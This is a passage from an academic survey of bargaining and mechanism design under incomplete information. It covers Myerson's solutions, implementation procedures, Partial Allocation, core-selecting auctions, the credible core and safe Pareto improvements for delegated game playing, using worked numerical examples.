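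This result depends on Myerson's assumption that nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off. Without it, maximising the product would favour the inflexible types even more. A flexible party would lose an average of $16.67 when meeting an inflexible one, and the two would trade only one time in six. The flexible types would expect to gain $16.67 overall and the inflexible types $10, which would raise the product to 167. Maximising the product compensates the unlucky type at the lucky type's expense, even though a seller is only one of his types.

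The case for the product is also weaker when the parties' types are related, for example if a high cost to the seller makes a high value to the buyer more likely. *The generalized Nash bargaining solution and incentive compatible mechanisms* (1992) shows that a modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's axioms determines the solution if the types are independent, but not otherwise.

### Tossing a coin for the right to dictate

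Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, started from a different idea of fairness. Suppose a coin toss decides which party may dictate the terms, and the other can only accept or refuse. In the example, both types of seller would ask $100. The flexible seller would do so because he would sell half the time and expect $50, compared with $20 if he asked $20. By the same reasoning, any buyer would offer $0. A flexible party therefore expects $50 as dictator and nothing otherwise, an average of $25, and an inflexible party averages $5.

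These are the payoffs of the third rule in the table. Myerson's random-dictatorship axiom requires a solution to allow the coin toss whenever no incentive compatible rule would be better for every type, and here none would. The arbiter doesn't have to ask for reports, because he can toss a coin to set the price at $100 or $0 and let the parties trade if both accept.

When the parties' preferences are known, tossing a coin to decide who chooses the outcome is usually wasteful. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* points out that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give the parties better outcomes on average.

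Myerson's second axiom, an adapted version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, covers such cases. Nash's proof enclosed the feasible set in a larger one whose upper edge was the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In the larger set, a coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives an average of (1, 1), which is efficient, so the random-dictatorship axiom selects it. The second axiom then implies that (1, 1) must also be chosen in the original set, where it is the Nash solution.

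The third axiom, probability invariance, requires the solution to stay the same when a party's probabilities and utilities change in a way that her choices can't reveal. For example, if we halve the probability she gives to one of her opponent's types and double her utilities against that type, she makes the same choices as before.

### Virtual utility

Myerson also characterised his 1984 solution as the rule that is efficient and fair in terms of virtual utility. Myerson (1982), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, explains that this differs from a party's real utility by exaggerating how far it is from the preferences of types that might imitate it. Flexible sellers are tempted to pose as inflexible ones, so an inflexible seller's virtual cost is higher than his true cost. In the example, the exaggeration is a quarter of the difference between the types:

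- The inflexible seller's virtual cost is 80 + ¼ · (80 − 0) = $100.
- The inflexible buyer's virtual value is 20 − ¼ · (100 − 20) = $0.

The flexible types keep their true values, because nobody wants to imitate them.

We can now apply Cognizant's midpoint rule to the virtual limits. Two flexible parties have limits of $0 and $100, so they trade at $50. An inflexible seller and a flexible buyer both have a limit of $100, so they trade at $100. A flexible seller and an inflexible buyer trade at $0. These are the prices in Myerson's 1984 solution.

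A deal between a flexible and an inflexible party creates $20 of real value but no virtual value under the virtual limits, so the mediator can refuse it. She approves half of these deals, because a flexible party would gain by lying if she approved any more.

Incentive compatibility only makes honesty one of the possible equilibria, and the midpoint rule showed that others can be much worse. Korpela and Lombardi (2018), in *(Interim) Bayesian efficiency implies two-agent Bayesian implementation*, find that if the parties' types are independent and each party's preferences depend only on its own information, some procedure reaches Myerson's 1984 solution without such harmful equilibria. In Pęski (2024), *Bargaining with Mechanisms*, the parties choose the rule themselves. In each round, a randomly chosen party proposes a whole mechanism, and the other accepts it or waits for the next round.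 If each party has two possible types, each party's expected payoff is the same in all equilibria.

### When the parties know each other

Two long-standing business partners may know each other's attitude to risk even if an outside arbiter doesn't. The arbiter could then design a game in which every equilibrium leads to the agreement he would have chosen if he had known what they know. But no such game exists for the Nash solution if each partner moves only once and both move at the same time.

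The $100 division shows why. When A and B are both risk-neutral, the Nash solution gives each $50, so the game must have an equilibrium with that result. In this equilibrium, no other move gives B anything B prefers to a certain $50. Now let B be risk-averse. A risk-averse person would also turn down any lottery that a risk-neutral person would turn down for a certain $50. The same moves are therefore still an equilibrium and still give each party $50, but the Nash solution now gives A $66.67 and B $33.33.

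Vartiainen (2006), in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, uses this example to show that the Nash solution violates Maskin monotonicity. This condition requires a rule to keep picking the same outcome when the parties' preferences change, unless the change makes some alternative newly attractive compared with that outcome. Vartiainen proves that no efficient and symmetric rule can meet this condition if it always picks a single pair of utilities.

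A rule that allows several outcomes can meet it. Vartiainen finds that the narrowest such rule that is also efficient and symmetric allows every efficient outcome that gives both parties at least half of their highest utility. For the risk-neutral A and the risk-averse B, the rule allows any split that gives A from $50 to $75. The Nash solution is always among the allowed outcomes, but the game can't guarantee that the parties will reach it.

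Haake and Trockel (2007), in *On Maskin monotonicity of solution based social choice rules*, show that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same defect. They remove it by letting the parties choose between whole bargaining solutions instead of particular agreements. But to carry out "the Nash solution" as an outcome, the arbiter would need to know the parties' utilities, and it doesn't. Savva (2018), in *Strong implementation with partially honest individuals*, shows that the Nash solution can instead be implemented among people who prefer the truth when lying gains them nothing.

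### Procedures with several stages

An arbiter can implement many more rules if the parties move in turn. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed that procedures with at most three stages can implement almost any rule when there is at least one private good, in many cases even with only two parties. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats, so the arbiter can use later stages to test what the parties say in earlier ones.

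J. V. Howard published a procedure of this kind for the Nash solution in 1992. A simple version works as follows:

1. A proposes a division.
2. B agrees, or objects by naming another division and a probability p.
3. If B objects, a lottery ends the talks with probability 1 − p, and both get nothing.
4. If the talks survive, A chooses between B's division and a gamble that gives A's own division with probability p and otherwise nothing.

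Suppose A asks for $80. B's best objection is to name the division that gives A $66.67, with p equal to 5/6. If the talks survive, A can have $66.67 for certain or a 5/6 chance of $80, which is worth the same, so A accepts B's division. B's expected utility from objecting is 5/6 · 5.77, or 4.81, compared with 4.47 from accepting the remaining $20. A gets $55.56 on average, and would have done better to ask for $60, which B would have accepted. A does best to ask for exactly $66.67, and B then agrees.

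This works because B's own interest leads B to maximise the Nash product. Let y be A's proposal and x the division that B names. To make A accept x, B needs u_A(x) = p · u_A(y). B's expected utility is then

p · u_B(x) = u_A(x) · u_B(x) / u_A(y)

By this time B can't change u_A(y), so the best x is the one with the largest product.

The parties lose nothing if A has judged B correctly, but a mistake can be expensive. Suppose A believes B is risk-averse, but B is risk-neutral. A asks for $66.67, and B's best objection is an equal split with p equal to 3/4. The talks then fail one time in four, so each party expects $37.50 instead of the $50 they could have had. The rule also works only if the parties cannot restart talks that the lottery has ended, since both would want to. Maskin and Sjöström (2002) discuss renegotiation of this kind in their survey of implementation theory.

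The procedure doesn't protect A against strategic delegation either, because B can still send an agent who really is risk-neutral.

Economists have found other procedures for several bargaining solutions. Miyagawa (2002), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, proposed a four-stage procedure for a large class of solutions, including the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Samejima (2005), in *A Note on Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, extended it to more than two parties. Hagiwara (2020), in a comment on Miyagawa's paper, identified an error in its main theorem and constructed two procedures that achieve what Miyagawa had intended. Duman and Trockel (2016), in *On non-cooperative foundation and implementation of the Nash solution*, modified Rubinstein's game of alternating offers so that it reaches the Nash solution exactly, whereas the original game only approaches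 it as the delay between offers shrinks.

Hervé Moulin's *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (1984) reaches that solution through an auction in which the parties bid "fractions of dictatorship". In a simple version, each party bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a division. The loser can accept the division, or refuse it and take a chance, equal to the winning bid, of dictating the outcome. If that chance fails, both parties get nothing.

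If A won the $100 auction with a bid of 50 per cent, B could refuse A's offer and have an even chance of the whole $100, a chance B values at $25. A would therefore offer B $25 and keep $75. But B would do better to bid slightly more, offer A about $50 and keep the rest. The bids therefore rise to 61.8 per cent, where winning is no better than losing. Whoever wins, A gets $61.80 and B gets $38.20, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because each gets the same share, 61.8 per cent, of the highest utility they could have had.

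### Throwing goods away

Neither party needs to know anything about the other under the Partial Allocation mechanism, which Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) introduced in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*. It divides goods that can be split into any proportions. The arbiter first works out the Nash solution from the reports. He then gives each party only a fraction of their Nash share and discards the rest. If all parties have equal weight, the fraction that party i keeps is

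fᵢ = (product of the others' utilities at the Nash solution) / (product of the others' utilities if i were absent)

So a party who takes more from the others keeps a smaller part of their own share.

Consider again the two families who divide 30 days at a beach house and 30 at a mountain cabin. For simplicity, a beach day is now worth 2 to family A and a mountain day 1, family B's values are the reverse, and each family adds up the value of its days. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives A the beach house and B the cabin. Under the ordinary Nash rule, A can gain by claiming that a mountain day is worth one and a half times as much as a beach day. Partial Allocation removes the gain:

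| | A is honest | A lies |
|---|---|---|
| A's Nash share | 30 beach days | 30 beach days, 5 mountain days |
| Its true value to A | 60 | 65 |
| Value of B's Nash share to B | 60 | 50 |
| What B would get without A | 90 | 90 |
| Fraction that A keeps | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| What A ends up with | 40 | 36.1 |

A's final utility is its true utility from its Nash share multiplied by the fraction it keeps. The numerator of this expression is the product of A's true utility and the others' reported utilities, which is exactly what the arbiter maximises if A reports honestly. The denominator is what the others would get without A, which A's report can't change. Honesty is therefore best for A whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. An invented goal has the same effect as a false report, so a principal also has no reason to give her agent a goal other than her own.

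When both families are honest, each keeps 20 days and both houses stand empty for ten. The waste depends on how much the parties want the same things. If A cared only about the beach and B only about the mountains, each would keep its whole share. If they shared one divisible good, the Nash solution would give each half, but each would keep only half of that, so half the good would go to waste. This waste would achieve nothing, because with a single good and utilities proportional to the amount received, the Nash solution is an equal split whatever the parties report.

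With two parties, each always keeps at least half of its Nash share. In larger groups, each keeps at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. This is because if one party left, the percentage gains of the others could add up to at most 100. The product of their utilities would grow most if they all gained equally. With n parties before the departure, it would then grow by a factor of (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1), which is always less than e.

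Other strategy-proof rules might waste less, but Cole and colleagues prove that none can guarantee two parties more than three quarters of their Nash shares. Suppose there are 200 ordinary items, each worth 1 to both parties, and each party also has a favourite worth about 200 to them and 1 to the other. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives each their favourite and half of the ordinary items, worth 300 in total. If one party instead claims that every item is worth 1, their Nash share becomes everything except the opponent's favourite. A rule that guarantees a fraction ρ of the Nash share must then give the liar about that fraction of the ordinary items, and of their favourite too, because they reported it as identical to the others. The liar gets about 400ρ. To remove the incentive to lie, the rule must give each party at least that much when both are honest, but they can't both get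 more than 300, so ρ is at most 3/4. For large groups, the limit falls to one half.

The losses can be much smaller when many people compete for each item. Cole and colleagues had in mind the Czech privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. Their second mechanism gives everyone one token and raises the prices of items that too many people want. It stops when each person can spend her whole token on one item that gives her the most value for the price. If every item would cost at least ten tokens in an equal-income market, everyone gets at least 10/11 of her Nash share.

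Partial Allocation does not deter every kind of lie. The arbiter must already know how each party's utility grows with the size of their share, so he can't use the mechanism to find out whether B is risk-averse. A party who gets nothing must also have zero utility, so the mechanism can't handle claims about outside offers. The families must also be unable to use the discarded days later, because if they expected to share them, the fraction A lost would no longer be a penalty for lying.

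### Payments for the harm to others

If the parties can pay money, the arbiter doesn't have to destroy goods. The best-known payments of this kind take their name from William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The arbiter chooses the outcome with the largest total reported value and charges each party for the loss that their presence causes the others:

payment of i = (the others' best total without i) − (the others' total with i)

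Each party's gain then equals the total value of the outcome minus an amount the party can't influence. Every party therefore wants the total to be as large as possible, and the arbiter can find the outcome with the largest total only if the parties report their preferences honestly.

Cole and colleagues show that Partial Allocation applies the same formula to the logarithms of the parties' utilities. Taking logarithms turns the Nash product into a sum, and the discarded fraction becomes the payment. Unlike money one party pays, which could in principle be useful to someone else, discarded goods benefit nobody.

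However, the payments rarely add up to zero. In the holiday sale, they are equivalent to the subsidised rule from the last section, and a sponsor has to add $90.

In other cases, money is left over. Suppose two families want the same beach house for August and neither owns it. It is worth $3,000 to the first family and $2,000 to the second. The first family gets the house and pays $2,000, the value the second family loses by not getting it. The arbiter can't give this money to the second family, because that family could then earn nearly $1,000 more by claiming that the house is worth almost $3,000 to it. If the money leaves the group, the first family gains $1,000 and the second gains nothing. A coin toss for the house would have given them $1,500 and $1,000 on average, so the rule that makes honesty the best choice leaves both worse off.

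The payments also require everyone to value money in the same way, so that the arbiter can add up what the parties report. Partial Allocation gives the same result if a party doubles all the values she reports, so two states with no common unit of value could in principle use it instead.

### What each rule requires people to know

| Rule | What the parties must know | What the designer must know | What they may lose |
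|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's solutions | Their own type and the probabilities of the other side's types | Every possible type and its probability | Worthwhile deals |
| Staged procedures | Each other's utilities | The possible agreements and the outcome without one | Nothing, unless somebody misjudges the other side |
| Partial Allocation | Their own utility | How utility grows with the size of a share | Up to half of the Nash share with two parties, and up to 63 per cent in large groups |
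| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments | Their own values in money | The possible agreements | A sponsor's subsidy, or money that leaves the group |

Cognizant's arbiter doesn't know the probabilities, its buyers and sellers don't know each other's limits, and nobody wants only part of a holiday. So of these four rules, only the payments would suit Cognizant. It would have to provide the $90 itself.

A fixed price would also make honesty the best choice, because neither side's report affects it, and it would need no subsidy. But if both limits could be anywhere from $600 to $1,200, the best fixed price would be $900, and the seller in the holiday sale, who won't accept less than $910, would turn it down.

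## Does the core survive misreporting and private information?

A fixed price gives a buyer and a seller no reason to misreport their preferences. With three or more parties, a rule that gives no one a reason to misreport may still choose a deal that some of them would rather leave. Whether they would leave depends on their preferences, which they can misreport. In one simple kind of market, a single rule gives everyone a reason to report honestly and always selects a core outcome.

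### Swapping single items

In 1974 Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf studied a market in which each person owns one item, has a use for only one, and pays no money. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cora share a cottage and each owns one summer month there:

| | Owns | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | June | August | July | June |
| Ben | July | August | June | July |
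| Cora | August | June | July | August |

The top trading cycles procedure, which Shapley and Scarf credited to David Gale, runs in rounds. Everyone points to the owner of their favorite month among those still available, which may be their own. Since each person points to someone, at least one closed loop must form. Each person in a loop takes the month of the person they pointed to and leaves, and the others start a new round.

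Here Ann and Ben both point to Cora, and Cora points to Ann. Ann and Cora swap months. Ben then has only himself to point to, so he keeps July.

Ben might suggest a three-way swap instead, in which Ann gets July, he gets August and Cora gets June. Everyone would be better off than with their own month. But Ann would do better still by swapping with Cora alone, because she would get August and Cora would still get June. If nobody is indifferent between two items, top trading cycles produces the only outcome that no group can leave in a way that helps at least one of its members and harms none. This test is slightly stricter than the usual one for the core, in which a group can block an outcome only if all its members gain. The three-way swap passes the usual test, because Cora gets June either way.

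The stricter test also affects whether agents have reason to report honestly. If an arbiter chose the three-way swap, Ann could claim that she would rather keep June than take July. The swap would then appear to harm her, and every remaining core outcome gives her August.

Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that top trading cycles is strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. Cycles among other people form regardless of what you report, so you can't get the items they trade. When you do join a cycle, reporting truthfully gets you the best item left. A principal therefore also has no reason to give her agent a false ranking.

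### Matching workers and firms

Unlike months, firms have preferences about whom they are matched with. Suppose that two firms have one post each. Worker 1 prefers firm A and worker 2 prefers firm B, while firm A prefers worker 2 and firm B prefers worker 1. An outcome is in the core if nobody would rather be unmatched and no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their current partners. This market has two core outcomes, one in which both workers get their first choice and one in which both firms do.

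If the rule favours the workers, firm A can claim that it would rather leave its post empty than hire worker 1. The only core outcome under these reports gives both firms their first choice, so firm A gains by lying. If the rule favours the firms, a worker can gain in the same way. Therefore, no rule that always selects a core outcome can make honesty the best choice for both sides, as Roth also showed in 1982.

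A rule can select a core outcome and give one side no reason to misreport. In a procedure that Gale and Shapley published in 1962, workers apply to firms in order of preference, and each firm keeps its best applicant so far and rejects the rest. Every worker gets the best job they could have in any core outcome, and workers do best to report honestly. A similar result holds when money changes hands. Dutta and Vohra (2003), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, note that if each buyer wants one item and everyone knows the sellers' values, choosing the core outcome that is best for the buyers gives them no reason to misreport.

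### Auctions of packages

An auction of one item is the simplest example. If the two highest bidders value it at $10 and $6, the core allows any price from $6 to $10. A second-price auction sets the price at $6, and the winner can't lower it by bidding less.

A Vickrey auction can produce an outcome outside the core when a bidder wants several items together. Suppose a seller has two licences. Bidders 1 and 2 each want one and value it at $10, while bidder 3 values the pair at $10 and a single licence at nothing. The licences should go to bidders 1 and 2. The auction charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. They get a total value of $10 with or without bidder 1, and the same is true for bidder 2, so both winners pay nothing. Bidder 3 would have paid the seller up to $10 for the pair, so the two of them block this outcome.

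For the outcome to be in the core, bidders 1 and 2 must pay at least $10 between them. A common rule takes the lowest total that the core allows and then the prices closest to the Vickrey payments, which makes $5 each. If the two report values r₁ and r₂, neither above $10 and together at least $10, bidder 1 pays

5 + (r₁ − r₂)/2

If bidder 1 reports $5, bidder 1 pays $2.50 and bidder 2 pays $7.50. Each dollar by which a winner understates their value shifts 50 cents of the price to the other winner. But if both report $4, bidder 3 wins the pair for $8, and half of the possible value is lost. Bidders 1 and 2 are in effect playing Nash's demand game over how to split the $10 payment. If ties go to them, any two reports that add up to exactly $10 are an equilibrium.

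Robert Day and Paul Milgrom nevertheless defend such auctions. A core price can never be lower than the Vickrey price, because the seller and the other bidders would then do better without that winner. The Vickrey price therefore limits how much a winner can save by lying, and in the example neither winner can save more than $5. Their paper *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions* (2006) shows that a core-selecting auction minimizes the incentives to misreport exactly when it always picks a bidder-optimal outcome, which is a core outcome that no other core outcome improves on for all the bidders.

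Day and Milgrom (2008), in *Core-selecting package auctions*, also compare these auctions with Vickrey's. Two weaknesses of Vickrey payments are easy to see in the example:

- If bidder 2 stayed away, the winner would have to pay $10. Bidder 2's arrival cuts the seller's revenue to nothing, so the seller has a reason to disqualify that bidder.
- Someone who values the pair at only $6 could register under two names and bid $10 for one licence under each. That person would get both licences for nothing.

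In a core-selecting auction, the seller gets $10 with or without bidder 2, and a bidder using the two false names would pay $10 in total. But *Core-selecting package auctions* overstated one advantage of these auctions. *Core-selecting package auctions: a comment on revenue-monotonicity* (2010) shows that with three or more items, no bidder-optimal auction can guarantee that higher bids never reduce the seller's revenue.

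### When bidders don't know each other's values

These auctions select an outcome that is in the core for the reported values but may not be in the core for the true values. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 each value one licence between $0 and $10, and bidder 3 values the pair of licences between $0 and $20, with every value in each range equally likely. The values are independent, and each bidder knows only its own.

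Bidder 3 does best to be honest, because if it wins, it pays the sum of the other two bids. Bidder 1 has to weigh two effects of a higher bid. It wins more often, but it also pays 50 cents more for each extra dollar whenever bidder 3's value lies between bidder 1's bid and the sum of the two smaller bidders' bids. These effects balance when

bid = true value − ½ · (average bid of the other small bidder)

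In equilibrium, bidders 1 and 2 each understate their value by $1.72, or bid nothing if their value is lower than that. As a result, in about 16 per cent of auctions, bidder 3 wins although the other two value the licences more. The rule is meant to protect revenue, but the seller earns $5.33 on average, compared with $5.83 under Vickrey payments.

Jacob Goeree and Yuanchuan Lien reached the same conclusion about revenue in 2016 for a simple setting with private values. They also proved more generally that if the Vickrey outcome is sometimes outside the core, no auction has an equilibrium that always leads to the core for the true values. The proof uses the same method as the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. Core outcomes are efficient, so they determine when each bidder wins and therefore the average gain each bidder must get to stay honest, which is the gain under Vickrey payments. But core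 prices are never below Vickrey prices and sometimes above them, so the average gain is too small.

An auctioneer who knows something about the bidders can sometimes avoid this result. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) builds on an auction that replaces each winner's value with the lowest one the auctioneer considers possible. The winner pays the highest total value the bidders could get after that replacement, minus the value the other bidders actually get. Suppose the auctioneer knows that bidders 1 and 2 value a licence at $5 or more and that bidder 3 values the pair at no more than $10. If bidder 1's value were only $5, the total would be $15, of which bidder 2 gets $10. Bidder 1 therefore pays $5 whatever it reports, and so does bidder 2. Both have a reason to report honestly, and together they pay the $10 that the core requires. If the auctioneer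 knows nothing about the bidders, the lowest possible value is zero, so the payments are the same as in a Vickrey auction and the impossibility result applies again.

### What may the members of a coalition tell each other?

The bidders know different things about themselves. Parties may also know different things about the world, and Robert Wilson showed in 1978 that the core then depends on what the members of a coalition tell each other before they leave. In his example, three people will each receive some amount of the same good, and three states of the world are equally likely. We can think of them as farmers who will harvest these amounts, in tonnes:

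| State | Farmer 1 | Farmer 2 | Farmer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A farmer who is about to harvest 5 tonnes knows it, and so knows the state. The other two know only that they will each harvest either 1 tonne or 3. All three dislike risk. One possible deal lets the farmer with 5 tonnes keep them and gives the others 2 tonnes each. In state a, for example, farmer 2 gives one tonne to farmer 3. Both want this insurance as long as neither knows which of them will harvest less.

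Wilson's coarse core lets a coalition object only based on facts that are common knowledge among its members. The insurance deal is in the coarse core but not in his fine core, which lets the members pool everything they know. In state a, farmer 1 could tell farmer 2 that a harvest of 3 tonnes is coming. Farmer 2 would then drop the insurance and could reward farmer 1 for the news, so the two would block the deal.

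In this example the fine core is empty. Any two farmers can work out the state by pooling what they know, and can then insist on at least their own harvest. The farmer who already knows the state can do the same alone. This rules out every deal except no trade. But before they share any information, all three would prefer a deal that gives the farmer with 5 tonnes slightly more than 5 and the others slightly less than 2 to no trade.

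Wilson proved that the coarse core is never empty under the usual assumptions about preferences. His proof treats each farmer as several players, one for each thing the farmer might know. He compared this to a party that puts a different subordinate in charge of each case.

### Which claims can a partner believe?

Wilson assumed that everyone can check the facts by the time the deal takes effect. If they can't, farmer 2 has to judge whether farmer 1's news is true. Dutta and Vohra therefore propose the credible core, in which a member's claim counts only if that member would gain from the objection when the claim is true but not when it is false.

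In one of their examples, a seller has no use for an item that buyer 1 values at $10 or $5 and buyer 2 at $6 or $1, with each value equally likely. Dutta and Vohra consider two deals in which buyer 1 gets the item if it is worth $10 to him, but buyer 2 receives $1 half of the time. Buyer 1 and the seller would like to cut buyer 2 out. When buyer 1's value is $10, their prospects are:

| | Buyer 1 expects | The seller expects | Price that would suit both better | Would buyer 1 offer it if his value were $5? |
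|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal X | $5.00 | $4.50 | $4.75 | Yes |
| Deal Y | $4.50 | $5.00 | $5.10 | No |

Under deal X, the seller can't believe buyer 1 if he offers $4.75 and claims to value the item at $10. He would make the same offer if he valued it at $5, because he gets nothing under the deal in that case. The seller expects $5 from the deal when buyer 1's value is $5, so she would lose by accepting. Under deal Y, buyer 1 would offer $5.10 only if he valued the item at $10, so the seller can accept. Deal X is in the credible core and deal Y isn't, although both are in the coarse core. Neither is in the fine core, where the seller would believe the buyer.

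Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, derive the same concept from votes. The members of a coalition vote on whether to replace the current deal with another, and the vote to replace it must be unanimous. The deals that no coalition would reject in any equilibrium make up the fine core if everyone can eventually check the facts, and the credible core if nobody can. A mediator who collects the members' reports before deciding whether to call a vote can make more objections succeed, so fewer deals survive.

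### Why the core can be empty

Wilson's coarse core, in which the parties can't share information, can be empty if outcomes must also give them a reason to report honestly. Vohra (1999) shows this with a three-consumer example in *Incomplete Information, Incentive Compatibility, and the Core*. Dutta and Vohra report that the core with this added requirement is never empty when there are only two consumers with ordinary preferences.

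The usual proof that a core exists combines the plans of smaller coalitions, much as the three firms' pairs could each work half the time. With private information, the combined plan can give someone a reason to lie even if the original plans did not. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of what she gets, and honesty gets her 4 units under either of two plans. Under the first plan, a lie would get her 16 units or nothing, with equal chances, depending on what the others report. Under the second, the same lie would get her 16 units exactly when the first would give her nothing. Honesty and the lie both give her an average utility of 2 under either plan, so she has no reason to lie. But if the group averages the plans, the lie gets her 8 units for certain, which raises her utility to about 2.83, while honesty still gives her 2.

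A lottery between the plans would remove her incentive to misreport. But every outcome of the lottery must use only the goods available, and plans made for different coalitions may together stay within that limit only on average.

Vohra's example allows no lotteries. Forges, Mertens and Vohra (2002), in *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects*, report that lotteries solve the problem in his example if the parties can sign an agreement before anyone learns anything private. But they construct another example with an empty core. In that example, the full group can use lotteries, pay money and throw goods away, while smaller coalitions can't use lotteries or throw goods away. One party knows everything, and what it knows affects how much the goods are worth to the others.

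### When an honest core exists

In Shapley and Scarf's housing market, the core is never empty if agreements can use lotteries, even with private information. Forges (2006) proves this in *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in Exchange Economies*, where how much people like each house depends on things that only some of them will learn. Each person's plan is a list of probabilities, one for each house. If we combine the plans of smaller coalitions with suitable weights, no person's probabilities add up to more than 1, and no house's do either. A mathematical theorem guarantees that some lottery over real assignments produces exactly these probabilities, so the combined plan is feasible. It also keeps everyone honest. The proof requires that each person can use only one house. It covers deals signed before anyone learns anything private, but Forges reports that the result also holds for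 Vohra's version of the coarse core, in which the parties already have their private information but can't share it.

Payments between the parties also help keep the core non-empty. Forges and colleagues show that if utility is linear in money and the parties can pay each other any amount, the core of deals signed in advance is non-empty for almost all endowments. It is also non-empty if each party's information is independent of the others' and affects only its own preferences.

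Even related information can help, as Forges shows with two sellers and two buyers of houses that may have termites. A sound house is worth $200,000 to a buyer, and its seller wants at least $120,000. An infested house is worth nothing to a buyer, but its seller still wants at least $90,000. Each house has an even chance of being sound, and neighbouring houses have the same condition three times out of four. One seller and one buyer can't trade by themselves, because the owner of an infested house would accept any price that the owner of a sound one would, and an average house is worth only $100,000 to the buyer.

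All four together can use each seller's report to check the other's. Each seller deals with one buyer:

- A seller who reports a sound house hands it over and receives $155,000 if the other seller also reports a sound house, or $95,000 if not.
- A seller who reports an infested house keeps it and receives $20,000.

The owner of a sound house expects $140,000 for it, a gain of $20,000. The owner of an infested house who lied would expect only $110,000, because the neighbour's house is probably infested too. He would also gain $20,000, no more than by telling the truth. Each buyer gains $20,000 on average, so the four traders share the full $80,000 that trade can create, and no smaller group can do better. But the buyers must commit before the sellers inspect the houses, because a buyer whose seller reports termites pays $20,000 and gets nothing in return.

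If the parties already have their private information when they negotiate and can tell each other about it, the credible core is the more relevant standard. Dutta and Vohra show that it is non-empty in several cases, provided that utility is linear in money:

- There are two parties and only one has private information.
- Each buyer wants one item and each seller has one, everyone knows the values on one side, and each party's value depends only on its own information.
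- A seller auctions one item. The buyers' information may affect each other's values, as long as each buyer's own information affects his own value most.
- Any one party's information is something the others could work out together, and there would be a core in every state if everyone knew it.

Myerson (2007), in *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information*, proves that a core exists even if a mediator organises the objections and chooses the objecting coalition at random. His proof assumes that the parties have independent types and can make side payments, and that the game meets a balance condition like Bondareva and Shapley's. The full group may also have to offer severance payments to discourage objections. Serrano and Vohra add that in Myerson's model the goods have to add up only on average. The credible core allows fewer objections, so it is also non-empty under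 his assumptions.

In a market with full information, the core shrinks towards the competitive outcome as the number of traders grows. Kamishiro and Serrano (2008) give an example in which neither the credible core nor Myerson's core converges in this way. They find that a stricter version of Myerson's core, in which information also spreads between the coalitions that a mediator might approach, does converge.

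## Can agents reduce the harm of failed bargaining without settling who gets what?

The Nash solution and the core are both standards for deciding which agreements to accept. Principals who can't agree on a standard may still agree that a failed negotiation should do less damage. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked whether principals can change their agents' instructions so that no principal ends up worse off, however the agents would otherwise have played. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

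It is safe because nobody has to predict how the agents would have bargained. An ordinary compromise depends on such a prediction. For example, if two countries each expect the other to back down in a territorial dispute, neither will accept an equal split.

### Two countries and a desert

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which acts as its agent. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. In each cell, Aliceland's payoff comes first:

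| | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland refrains, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland demands, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each commission does better with an army whatever the other does. Both therefore arm, which leaves the four cells at the top left. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each would rather give way than fight but would like the other to give way, and the parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do.

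The parliaments can change both commissions' instructions together. They forbid armies, and they tell each commission to treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as a war:

| | Payoffs with armies | Agents' goals under the new instructions | True payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
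| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the agents:

- If one action is always worse than another, removing it doesn't change how the agents play.
- Agents play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent, or isomorphic, if we can match their moves one to one so that each player's payoffs differ only in their zero and unit.

Together these assumptions imply that a commission without an army will demand the desert exactly when it would have demanded it with one. If both would have demanded it, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, the payoffs stay the same. For example, if each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, the chance of war is 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But both parliaments can accept the change without knowing these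 probabilities.

The plan only works if the commissions are given the invented fear of an unarmed clash. If the parliaments banned armies but left the commissions' goals alone, each commission would do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did. Both would demand it, and each country would get 1. This would be worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2 because the other gave way.

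Each instruction must also depend on the other country giving the same one. If Bobbesia's commission went unarmed whatever Aliceland did, Aliceland could send an army and get 5.

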